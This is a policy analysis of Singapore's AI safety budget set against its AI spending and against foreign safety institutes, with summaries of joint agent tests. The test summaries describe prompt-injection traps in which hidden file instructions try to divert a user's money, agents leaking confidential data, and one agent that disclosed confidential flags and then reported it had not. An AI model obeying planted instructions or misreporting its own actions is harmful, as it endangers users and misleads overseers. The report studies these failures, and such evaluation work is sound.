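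The AI-for-Science programme, which funds AI tools that speed up research in other fields, is hard to add to the floor with confidence. The government announced S$120 million for it in October 2024. Lee (2026), in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, reported on one of its eight projects, a S$10 million materials laboratory. In one part of the RIE2030 plan the government treats the programme as part of the AI research plan, but in a note on the budget it lists the two as separate initiatives under different headings. If the S$120 million is extra and covers five years, it adds S$24 million a year and lowers the baseline to 2.9 per cent.

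Including unpublished safety budgets would raise the ratio. Under RIE2030 the government will start an AI Security Programme covering AI as a "target, tool and threat". It has published neither the programme's budget nor the share for protecting AI systems themselves, which is the only part counted here as safety work. It also expects the Digital Trust Centre to develop and test technologies for safe AI under RIE2030, but has not published a budget for this work. The 1.9 per cent in the table is therefore unlikely, because it assumes that the centre's grant ends and nothing replaces it.

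Safety spending is so much smaller than AI spending that omitting S$1 million of it changes the ratio about as much as omitting S$33 million of AI spending. The high AI total is S$124 million a year more than the low one, but an extra S$3.8 million of safety spending, or 19 officials at S$200,000 each, would keep the ratio the same. The AI total probably omits more dollars, since it leaves out the business grants and the tax deduction, but a modest error in the safety total could still change the ratio more.

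### Hardware and salaries

A fair objection to this calculation is that much of the AI money buys expensive chips, whereas safety work consists mostly of people designing tests and reading results. A government could therefore lower its safety ratio by buying more processors, even if it kept all its safety researchers.

The 2024 pledge includes up to S$500 million for compute, or S$100 million a year. Excluding this reduces the annual AI total to S$300 million and raises the baseline ratio from 3.1 to 4.1 per cent, so safety would still be a small part of the spending. The research plan may also include computing costs that the government has not listed.

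Safety researchers also need compute, because they run large models through thousands of test questions. Some may use machines bought with the S$500 million pledged in 2024. If so, part of that money supports safety work, although no published figure shows how much.

Research funding gives a closer comparison, since both the Digital Trust Centre and the research plan pay universities and public institutes to employ researchers. The centre's whole S$10 million is 5 per cent of the plan's S$200 million, and the S$4 million estimated from its staff list is 2 per cent. If responsible AI received an even share of the plan's money, and that share were counted as safety research instead of AI research, safety would receive S$20.7 million and AI S$183.3 million, a ratio of 11 per cent.

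Training targets are a poor substitute for spending figures because the ratio depends heavily on which AI target is used. The Digital Trust Centre aims to train 100 people in digital trust research, while MDDI wants to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, an increase of about 10,000, or 100 for every person the centre trains. But the ministry's accelerated master's programme, which trains AI researchers, has only 50 places, half the centre's target. The master's programme is the closer comparison, because most practitioners will work for companies and they include people who apply existing tools.

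The number of people working on safety is more useful, though no agency publishes it. If each of the centre's five main AI safety research projects received the full S$2 million over three years, and each person cost S$200,000 a year including overheads, the projects could employ about 17 people full time. Adding the eight centre researchers who have stated an interest in AI safety gives about 25. The total could be lower, because the awards may have been smaller and some of the eight may spend much of their time on privacy or other work.

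## Adjusting for Singapore's size

Adjusting for population or GDP does not change the ratio of safety spending to AI spending, because both amounts are divided by the same number. On the baseline count, Singapore spends S$12.3 million on safety and S$400 million on AI, or about S$2.02 and S$65.60 for each of its 6.1 million residents. Safety spending is 3.1 per cent of AI spending in both cases.

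Size matters when comparing Singapore's budget with another country's. Britain, which has 11 times as many people, plans to spend £60 million a year on its institute, while Singapore's grant averages S$10 million a year. Dividing spending by population or by GDP adjusts for size, but the two methods rank the countries differently.

### Population, GDP and exchange rates

The populations and GDP figures below are rounded values for 2025.

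| | Population, million | GDP, own currency | Value of one unit in S$ | GDP per resident, S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.1 | S$750 billion | 1 | 123,000 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | £3.0 trillion | 1.71 | 74,000 |
| Canada | 41.5 | C$3.2 trillion | 0.92 | 71,000 |
| Australia | 28 | A$2.8 trillion | 0.90 | 90,000 |
| European Union | 450 | €18.5 trillion | 1.50 | 62,000 |
| United States | 342 | US$30.5 trillion | 1.28 | 114,000 |

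The pound rate comes from The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to S$205.2 million in October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the same sum at US$161 million, which gives nearly the same result at the January 2026 dollar rate. The Canadian rate combines that dollar rate with a 2024 conversion by CSIS. The Australian and euro rates are approximate, but an error of a few per cent would not change the order of any countries below. A share of GDP needs no exchange rate, since the budget and the GDP are in the same currency.

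In Singapore's official statistics, "resident" covers only citizens and permanent residents, about 4.2 million people, and leaves out foreign workers and students. Other countries include most such people in their populations, so Singapore's total population of 6.1 million is the right number here. Using 4.2 million would make its spending per head look 45 per cent higher.

Foreign companies earn a large part of Singapore's GDP and can send the profits home, so Singapore's national income is more than a tenth smaller than its GDP. Any budget is therefore a smaller share of GDP than of national income.

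### What replaced the 2024 budgets

Many comparisons still use figures from 2024, when CSIS put the British institute's spending at about £50 million a year. On that figure, Britain spent S$1.24 per resident, and Singapore spent S$1.64 if the whole Digital Trust Centre grant is counted. Britain spent more relative to GDP, about £17 per £1 million compared with Singapore's S$13 per S$1 million, because Singapore's GDP per resident is about two-thirds higher.

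The British figure has since risen. DSIT (2025), the British technology department, gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. This would add £40 million a year if it covers the three financial years from April 2027, bringing the annual budget to £100 million, but only £24 million a year if it covers five.

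An older British figure, "£100 million secured until 2030", can be mistaken for a total for the whole period. The Centre for Future Generations lists it among the key findings of a briefing, but explains further down that the £100 million was an initial investment and that the government had also promised to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030.

Canada has announced C$50 million for its institute twice. The first sum was for five years from 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The second came in the national AI strategy of June 2026. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* says the second sum will "expand" the institute, which suggests new money. But the amounts are identical, so both announcements may refer to the same money, as may Singapore's two S$50 million announcements in 2021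 and 2022. Canada's budget is C$10 million a year if the two sums are the same, and C$20 million a year if they are separate and the second also covers five years.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission centred on American competitiveness, according to the blog hey.paris. The US$10 million often quoted for the institute is its 2024/25 funding, from before the change. The Biden administration had asked Congress for US$47.7 million more for the institute and related work on AI standards, but this was only a request. The new American body and the Canadian AI Safety Institute are both abbreviated as CAISI, so their budgets are easy to confuse.

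The European Union's equivalent is the AI Office, which started with €46.5 million moved by the Commission from existing budgets. The office also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes innovation, so only part of the money pays for safety testing. France has a separate evaluation centre, which is not included in that sum.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, and planned to open it in early 2026. If the money covers four years, as Australian budgets usually do, the institute gets about A$7.5 million a year.

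Japan and South Korea also have institutes, but the table below leaves them out because any funding figure would be a guess. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed Japan's funding as "unclear" and left South Korea out of its comparison because its government had announced few details.

### The institutes side by side

The last column gives the budget per million of GDP, in local currency. S$13 per S$1 million is 0.0013 per cent of GDP.

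| Institute | Annual budget | S$ million | Per resident, S$ | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, whole grant | S$10 million | 10 | 1.64 | 13 |
| Singapore, narrow count | S$4.9 million | 4.9 | 0.80 | 6.5 |
| UK, planned budget | £60 million | 103 | 1.49 | 20 |
| UK, with £120 million over three years | £100 million | 171 | 2.48 | 33 |
| Canada, 2024 money only | C$10 million | 9.2 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
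| Canada, both sums | C$20 million | 18.4 | 0.44 | 6.3 |
| Australia, over four years | A$7.5 million | 6.7 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| EU AI Office, over five years | €9.3 million | 14 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| United States, 2024/25 | US$10 million | 12.8 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Singapore used to spend more per resident than Britain, but Britain's £66 million in 2025/26 came to S$1.64 a resident, the same as Singapore's figure. The planned fall to £60 million would have put Singapore slightly ahead again, but the new £120 million puts Britain ahead even if the government spreads it over five years. Britain spends more as a share of GDP in all of these cases.

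Singapore's position also depends on counting the whole grant. The narrow count, the closest match to the British institute's work, comes to S$0.80 per resident. That is about half the British figure under the planned £60 million budget and a third of the figure under a £100 million budget. Singapore would have to spend S$9.1 million a year on comparable work to match the smaller British budget per resident, or S$15 million to match it as a share of GDP. For the larger budget, the amounts are S$15.1 million and S$25 million.

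Singapore's middle total of S$12.3 million is S$2.02 per resident. This figure should not be compared with the British institute's spending alone, because it includes work by IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the Cyber Security Agency, and British regulators and research funders do similar work outside the institute.

Counting all of Britain's AI security money would overstate its spending on AI safety. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade body techUK, puts "AI security" funding in the autumn 2026 package at more than £415 million. Of this, £165 million is for protection against biological threats and £130 million is for cyber defence, mostly to use AI rather than to test it. By the rule applied to Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, only the institute's £120 million clearly counts. A further £40 million, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists for a unit to investigate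 incidents with rogue AI agents, would also count, but the table leaves it out because it goes to a new body.

Canada may be the fairest comparison because its institute resembles Singapore's. In Canada, a government office handles policy and foreign relations, while outside researchers do much of the technical work through grants and projects with the National Research Council, the federal research agency. The two budgets are close in absolute terms, but per resident, Singapore's narrow count is nearly twice Canada's higher figure. As a share of GDP, they are about equal.

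### Spending on AI per resident

The British government's 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £240 million matches DSIT's £60 million a year for four years, so the £2 billion very probably covers the same four years. That leaves £440 million a year for the rest of the plan, including more computing capacity for researchers and a unit that backs British AI companies.

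UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says this sum includes work UKRI does on behalf of DSIT, so some of it may already be in the £2 billion. The low estimate leaves out this money, and the high estimate adds all of it.

Canada's June 2026 strategy contains C$2.3 billion, according to Swensrude's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) describes it as a five-year plan. Subtracting the C$50 million for the institute leaves C$450 million a year. The high estimate adds nearly C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure from the previous budget. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026*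 reports that C$800 million of that came from an earlier programme, and the new strategy may include some of it again.

| | AI spending a year | Per resident, S$ | Per million of GDP | Institute as % of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$400–524 million | 66–86 | 533–699 | 2.5–1.9 |
| United Kingdom | £440–840 million | 11–21 | 147–280 | 13.6–7.1 |
| Canada | C$450–635 million | 10–14 | 141–198 | 2.2–1.6 |

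The last column uses the smallest budget for each foreign institute and the whole grant for Singapore.

Singapore spends at least three times as much on AI per resident as Britain and more than four times as much as Canada. The gap is smaller as a share of GDP, but Singapore spends nearly twice as much as Britain even on the comparison that makes its lead smallest. Its safety budget per resident, however, is no higher than Britain's. If Singapore gave its safety institute 7.1 per cent of its AI spending, the lowest of the British proportions, the institute would get about S$29 million a year.

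These AI totals are less comparable than the institute budgets. The Canadian total omits programmes from earlier budgets, such as the C$100 million to help small businesses use AI listed in the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The British total omits AI research elsewhere in UKRI's budget, and Singapore's omits tax relief and several business grants. Britain's autumn 2026 package includes about £288 million in growth and company support, which would add only around S$2 a resident a year to British spending if the government spent it over three years.

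Singapore's small population also explains some of its high spending per resident. A national supercomputer costs about the same in any country, but Singapore divides that cost among fewer people.

Singapore's AI spending total should exclude investments by state funds. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for the American AI company Anthropic in February 2026. GIC contributed only part of that sum, and it invests to earn a return. Counting even a tenth of the round as AI spending would add about US$500 per resident.

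### The comparison with private investment

*The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, published in September 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compares public funding for AI safety with private investment in AI. It argues that a country whose investors put more into AI should spend more on AI safety. The United States did badly in this comparison because American companies attract far more private AI money than those of any other country with a safety institute. Singapore was among the peers that had announced more safety funding than the United States.

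Those announcements covered different periods, however. The American US$10 million was for one year, while Singapore's US$37 million was for five, or US$7.4 million a year. Canada's sum comes to about US$7.2 million a year. The United States was therefore spending more a year than Singapore or Canada, and only Britain was far ahead. The group acknowledged part of this when it called the annualised American figure "middling at best". It also had to assume a five-year period for the EU's money.

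Private investment is a poor denominator for Singapore in particular because the amount depends on where a few large companies choose to raise money and can change sharply from year to year. If investors put S$1 billion into AI in Singapore one year, the Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million would be 1 per cent of that. If OpenAI also spent all of its promised S$300 million that year, the figure would fall to 0.8 per cent, although the government had changed nothing.

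The comparison also counts the whole Digital Trust Centre grant as safety spending and leaves out AI companies' spending on testing their own models. Its basic idea is still reasonable for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In Singapore, the main risks come from using models built elsewhere, and investment in local firms is a poor measure of those risks.

### Fixed costs and the smallest useful team

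Some costs of safety testing do not grow with a country's population. A team testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack must write the tasks, run them, and employ someone who can tell a real attack from one that only looks real.

The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in 2024, according to CSIS. Dividing that year's typical budget of about S$12.8 million by those numbers gives S$430,000 to S$640,000 per staff member. This is only a rough guide, because the budget and staff numbers are typical values, not figures from a single institute. Even the lower figure is far above the S$200,000 per person assumed earlier for IMDA officials, probably because testing also needs computing power, outside specialists and research grants.

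At those costs, the narrow Singapore count of S$4.9 million would fund only 8 to 11 people. At S$200,000 a person it would fund 24 or 25, which is within the range CSIS found, but it would leave nothing for computers or contractors.

A typical 2024 institute would cost Singapore S$2.10 per resident, which is more than Britain's planned budget per resident. The same institute would cost Britain S$0.19 per resident. Singapore therefore has to spend 11 times as much per resident to have the same team, so a high figure per resident may only reflect its small population. If Singapore matched Canada's lower spending per resident, it would have S$1.35 million a year, enough for about seven people and no equipment.

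A small country doesn't have to pay for everything itself. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and governments and companies elsewhere use it. CSIS argued that institutes could save money by dividing up the work. Canada's institute pledged C$1 million to a British-led research fund for AI alignment, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That was a tenth of the Canadian institute's average annual budget under its 2024 funding.

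Sharing weakens the case for a large national team, but officials still need a team that can judge whether a foreign test result applies to a hospital or bank in Singapore. If every small country waited for Britain to do the testing, Britain would also choose which risks came first. CSIS recommended that members of the institutes' network have a say in proportion to the money, time and expertise they bring. That rule would favour countries that contribute more in total over those that contribute more per person.

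### Fair shares by income and by use

Fixed costs explain how much a country needs to spend to be useful, but not how much it ought to contribute. The argument for using GDP rather than population is that safety research benefits people in many countries, as a vaccine trial does, and richer countries can afford to pay more.

The six institutes in the table spend about S$155 million a year, counting their lower budgets and Singapore's whole grant. Singapore has 0.65 per cent of the six governments' combined population and just under 1 per cent of their combined GDP, so its share of that total would be S$1.0 million by population or S$1.5 million by GDP. It actually spends S$10 million, or S$4.9 million on the narrow count, and both figures are far above either share. This is mostly because the United States and the EU spend very little for their size, while Britain pays two-thirds of the total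 with 7 per cent of the population. No government has agreed that S$155 million is the right total, however, and if it is too low, a country could exceed its share and still spend too little.

A third way to divide the cost is by how much each country uses AI. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to population. The ranking is from Anthropic's own 2026 index, which puts Singapore's use at nearly six times the level its population would predict. Multiplying Singapore's population-based share by six gives about S$6 million a year, or about S$9 million if the British and Canadian budgets are at their higher levels. The whole grant is enough to cover either amount, but the narrow count is lower than both.

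That calculation probably sets Singapore's share too high. The other five are also rich places where people are likely to use Claude more than their populations would predict, so Singapore's use is less than six times theirs. Counting only Claude use also makes a country look less exposed than it is if people there prefer another company's model. Heavy use does not necessarily mean high risk either, because a programmer who asks Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet adds as much to the count as a hospital that lets it summarise patient records.

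Still, AI use is a better guide to Singapore's stake in safety than population or private investment. The government is paying to spread AI through the economy, and if it succeeds, faults in foreign models will affect more of the country's banks, hospitals and public services. A safety budget tied to AI use would rise as AI spread, while one tied to population would barely change.

### Which measure suits a small state

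The absolute budget is the most useful measure for judging whether Singapore's institute can do its job, because the cost of a test does not depend on the size of the country. The share of GDP is better than spending per resident for judging whether the government contributes fairly, since it allows for Singapore's high income and is not affected by exchange rates. Even if national income were 15 per cent below GDP, the whole grant would be S$16 per S$1 million, still less than Britain's £20 per £1 million.

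Spending per resident is the least informative of the measures, though it makes Singapore look best. A small country's figure is higher because its unavoidable costs are spread over fewer residents, and the measure doesn't account for how rich the country is.

Singapore's spending on AI safety is reasonably high for its income but low in absolute terms. On the narrow count, it spends about the same share of GDP as Canada does at its higher budget and more than twice Australia's share, and only Britain is clearly ahead. But its S$4.9 million is less than two-fifths of the typical institute budget in 2024 and about a twentieth of Britain's planned budget. Matching the typical institute would take about S$7.9 million more a year, or 2 per cent of what Singapore spends on AI.

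## What the safety money has produced

By the narrow count, Singapore spends S$4.9 million a year on AI safety. Whether that is too little depends partly on what the money has produced. The Singapore AI Safety Institute contributed to three joint studies with foreign institutes that appeared in 2026. IMDA hosted the second of two international meetings on safety research, and the government signed agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic.

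### Testing agents in nine languages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools, for example to send emails or move money. The international network of safety institutes tested agents in its third joint exercise, in which eight countries and the European Commission took part. The UK AI Security Institute dates the first two exercises to November 2024 and February 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the UK institute led the cybersecurity part and Singapore's led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

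The Singapore-led part had 156 tasks per language, most of them adapted from public test sets. The partners translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. There were three types of task:

- **Harmful requests**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- **Harmless requests with a trap**, such as reading a file that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the hidden instruction did not succeed.
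- **Harmless requests that are easy to mishandle**, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked the user first.

Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, IMDA's tool for testing generative AI, with two models as agents. Human reviewers judged records of the agents' actions. The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but only for the larger model. In the network's previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent.

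These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, so some of the low scores come from agents' incompetence. In the third type of task, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools, and failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30 per cent in English. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The more useful result concerns the language models that companies often use to grade other models, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks and were usually more lenient. When an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a company that relied on automated grading in those languages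 could think its product safer than it is.

### Data leaks in routine work

The test with South Korea's institute used agents that nobody was trying to trick. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave the agents 12 office and customer service tasks, six from each institute. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent should send that reminder only to its own colleagues.

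Each institute built its own test system and ran every job ten times with each of three models, for 360 runs per institute. A fourth model played the human user and graded the runs, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each job. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole job correctly and handled all the data safely.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's jobs on Singapore's system | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
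| Singapore's jobs on Korea's system | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea's jobs on Singapore's system | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea's jobs on Korea's system | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

The agents leaked no data in most steps of the failed runs. They met at least 80 per cent of the separate safety requirements, but missing one failed the whole run. Model B's 58.3 per cent came from 60 runs. It handled the data safely in all of them, so every failure was a mistake in the job itself.

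Other agents did their jobs well but still leaked confidential information. In one job, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asks for details of the supplier, which the agent must keep confidential. On Singapore's system, Models A and C met every requirement for the job but broke at least one data rule in every run. A company that checked only whether the work was finished would have approved both. In another job, an agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on her account and then reported that it had not revealed them.

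Five of the six pairs of results in the table are within five points of each other, although Baek and colleagues emphasise how much the scores varied between the two systems. The exception is Model B on Singapore's jobs, where the gap is 23 points. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's jobs that reached a limit on the number of steps. If those runs counted as failures, the two systems would be within two points of each other for all three models on Korea's jobs. The finding that agents rarely complete such work without any error is therefore fairly solid, but the exact score of a particular model is not.

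The institute had already published an account of this exercise in January, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The January and June reports describe the same collaboration, so it counts once among the institute's tests.

### Do automated judges agree with each other?

The study with Canada, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at language models as judges. The researchers had one model answer 356 questions, of which 300 asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six models, including the one that had written the answers, then judged each answer on safety and five other criteria.

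The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the judges always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Judges can agree often by chance alone. If two judges each labeled 90 of 100 answers "safe" without reading them, they would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and alpha would be about 0. If they agreed on 91, they would disagree half as often as expected by chance, and alpha would be about 0.5.

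For advice and decisions, the judges agreed on safety 74 to 79 per cent of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero in every language. One reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of this advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. For violence and similar subjects, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61. Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version had no warnings, although the English version had none either.

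The study has no human verdicts for comparison, so it shows that the judges disagree but not which are right. The published agreement figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six criteria for advice and decisions, probably because of a copying error. More capable judges than these six might agree more often.

Singapore's part in this study was small. Canada's National Research Council carried it out for the Canadian institute, and one of the four authors works at IMDA. The Singapore institute nonetheless lists the study among its own tests.

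### The exchange and the Singapore Consensus

The institute and IMDA also bring researchers together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) dates the meeting to May 2025, perhaps because the institute published the outcome on 8 May.

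That outcome was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025), which has 88 authors, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It divides the research into three areas: building AI systems that people can trust, assessing the risks of those systems, and monitoring and correcting them once they are in use. The idea is defence in depth, in which a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses.

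The second exchange took place from 17 to 19 May 2026 and updated the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government safety institutes. It gives more attention to autonomous agents, misuse and societies' ability to cope with AI incidents. The participants also went beyond research for the first time, discussing how companies should manage the risks of the agents they build and use.

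The participants agreed on which problems researchers should work on, but the Consensus does not oblige any government or company to pay for that work or to delay a model. IMDA argued before the 2026 meeting that investment in safety research has to grow faster to keep pace with commercial AI development. By that standard, Singapore's own safety spending, at 3.1 per cent of its AI spending on the baseline count, also looks low.

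The Consensus has been useful in diplomacy. TechNode Global reported that Singapore used the 2025 version as the basis for a ministerial meeting on digital trust. Singapore's institute signed a joint statement on cooperation with the French institute the same week. IMDA had already worked with NIST to match AI Verify's generative AI checks to an American framework.

Meetings are cheap compared with laboratories. If the organisers spent S$5,000 on each of 100 participants, an exchange would cost S$0.5 million, about a tenth of the narrow safety total. IMDA set up the event, so much of the cost may fall outside the Digital Trust Centre's grant.

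### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and have no legal force. CNA reported that the two would cooperate on research (including tests of agents and of AI in several languages), information exchange and policy. On policy, IMDA, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Microsoft will study how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to the most advanced models, and they plan to publish a white paper. Berita Harian's Malay-language report *IMDA, Microsoft perdalam kerjasama aspek keselamatan AI* lists safety testing as one purpose of that access.

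A white paper about access does not itself provide access. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* notes that Microsoft is not a leading developer of advanced models like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, but it would presumably need their permission to show anyone their unreleased models. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

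Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced models, signed an agreement with MDDI that was announced on 14 October 2026. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate Anthropic's models for safety and security. The agreement also covers capability building and responsible adoption. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said that when the company trains a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". This is a good argument for testing models before release, but the reported terms do not include such testing.

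Neither agreement, as reported, gives Singapore access to models before release. A firm commitment would specify which models the institute can test, how long before release, and whether it can publish what it finds. The full texts may include such terms, but if they did, the government would have good reason to announce them.

The state also has commercial ties to Anthropic. GIC has invested in the company, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency use its coding tool. These ties might make it easier for Singapore to get access. They also make it more important that the institute can publish critical results, because the state would be examining a company it has invested in and buys from.

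### Safety rules like civil aviation's

On 17 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Teo wrote on LinkedIn that AI would eventually need safeguards like those of civil aviation, and that the practical work had to start now. According to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she reasoned that neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without the thousands of standards and rules that cover how companies build and service aircraft, how airports operate and how staff train.

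She said that for Singapore this meant developing ways to test AI, strengthening its ability to evaluate advanced models, and giving organisations practical guidance. Her examples were all existing programmes: AI Verify, the safety institute, the government's model governance frameworks and the scientific exchange.

Singapore is far from having an aviation-style safety system for AI. An aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft or stop an airline from flying, whereas AI Verify is voluntary and the safety institute cannot keep a model off the market. Building such a system would take new laws as well as a larger budget. Companies could bear much of the cost, as they do in aviation, so public spending need not grow in proportion.

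The report of Teo's post mentioned no new safety money, and none appears to have followed by December 2026. In the six weeks after the post, the government announced S$45 million to help manufacturers adopt AI and S$150 million for Marvel-AI, its materials research platform. Officials had probably planned both well before September, so the timing is weak evidence of priorities. Britain, though, promised its institute another £120 million in October.

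### The case for specialisation

Singapore may get a lot of influence from a small budget by choosing subjects that larger institutes leave open. The joint agent test supports this reading. It covered 156 tasks in nine languages with two agents, which produced 2,808 records to review. Each institute reviewed one to three languages, so Singapore led the test while checking at most a third of the records. Singapore supplied the software, the reviewer instructions and most of the analysis, and its partners supplied people who spoke the languages.

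The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has also cited the network's work. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers tests of whether AI models help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It cites an earlier exercise in which the network translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found that automated judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum credits Singapore with leading the exercise, but *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it together.

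Evidence that a developer changed a model or a test because of the work would be a stronger sign of influence than a citation, but there is none here.

Singapore's advantage in languages also depends heavily on its partners. The agent test did not include Malay or Tamil, two of Singapore's four official languages, or Thai, Vietnamese or Indonesian. The institute covers the region better through its red-teaming challenge. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. They found that simple prompts could make applications leak data and that the applications behaved inconsistently across languages.

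### The case that the money mainly serves business

The other reading is that the money mostly buys testing aids that help companies adopt AI, and little capacity to examine the most advanced models independently. The government's aims support this. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that MDDI wanted the Global AI Assurance Pilot to expand the market for testing. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025) notes that IMDA added agents and data leakage to the risks covered when it made the scheme permanent. The institute's test of data leaks therefore addresses a problem that companies in the scheme also face.

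The Korean and Singaporean researchers did not name the three agent models they tested. They accessed all three through the standard APIs that developers sell to customers, so a consultancy could have run the same test. Singapore's part of the agent exercise covered fraud and data leaks, while Britain led the cybersecurity part, which is closer to the dangers that worry governments most. No published Singapore-led test examines whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

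The institute has not published its number of staff, but the list of contributors to the agent test gives a rough indication. The names appear to be grouped by country, and the first 12 of the 70 seem to be Singapore's. The study with Korea adds one more. Some of these 13 people probably work on safety only part of the time. The total is close to the 8 to 11 people that the narrow budget would support at a typical foreign institute's cost per person.

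This evidence may also be incomplete, because institutes sometimes test models in confidence and Singapore may have done work that it cannot describe. Tests of ordinary office agents count as safety work too, and a Singapore hospital or bank is more likely to leak patient or customer data than to be attacked with an AI-designed weapon. It is reasonable for a country that mostly uses foreign models to start with these tests.

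The published record offers good evidence that Singapore has influenced work on languages and agent testing, but only weak evidence that it can independently examine the most advanced models. Money could pay for more testers and computing power, but developers would still decide whether Singapore saw a model before its release.
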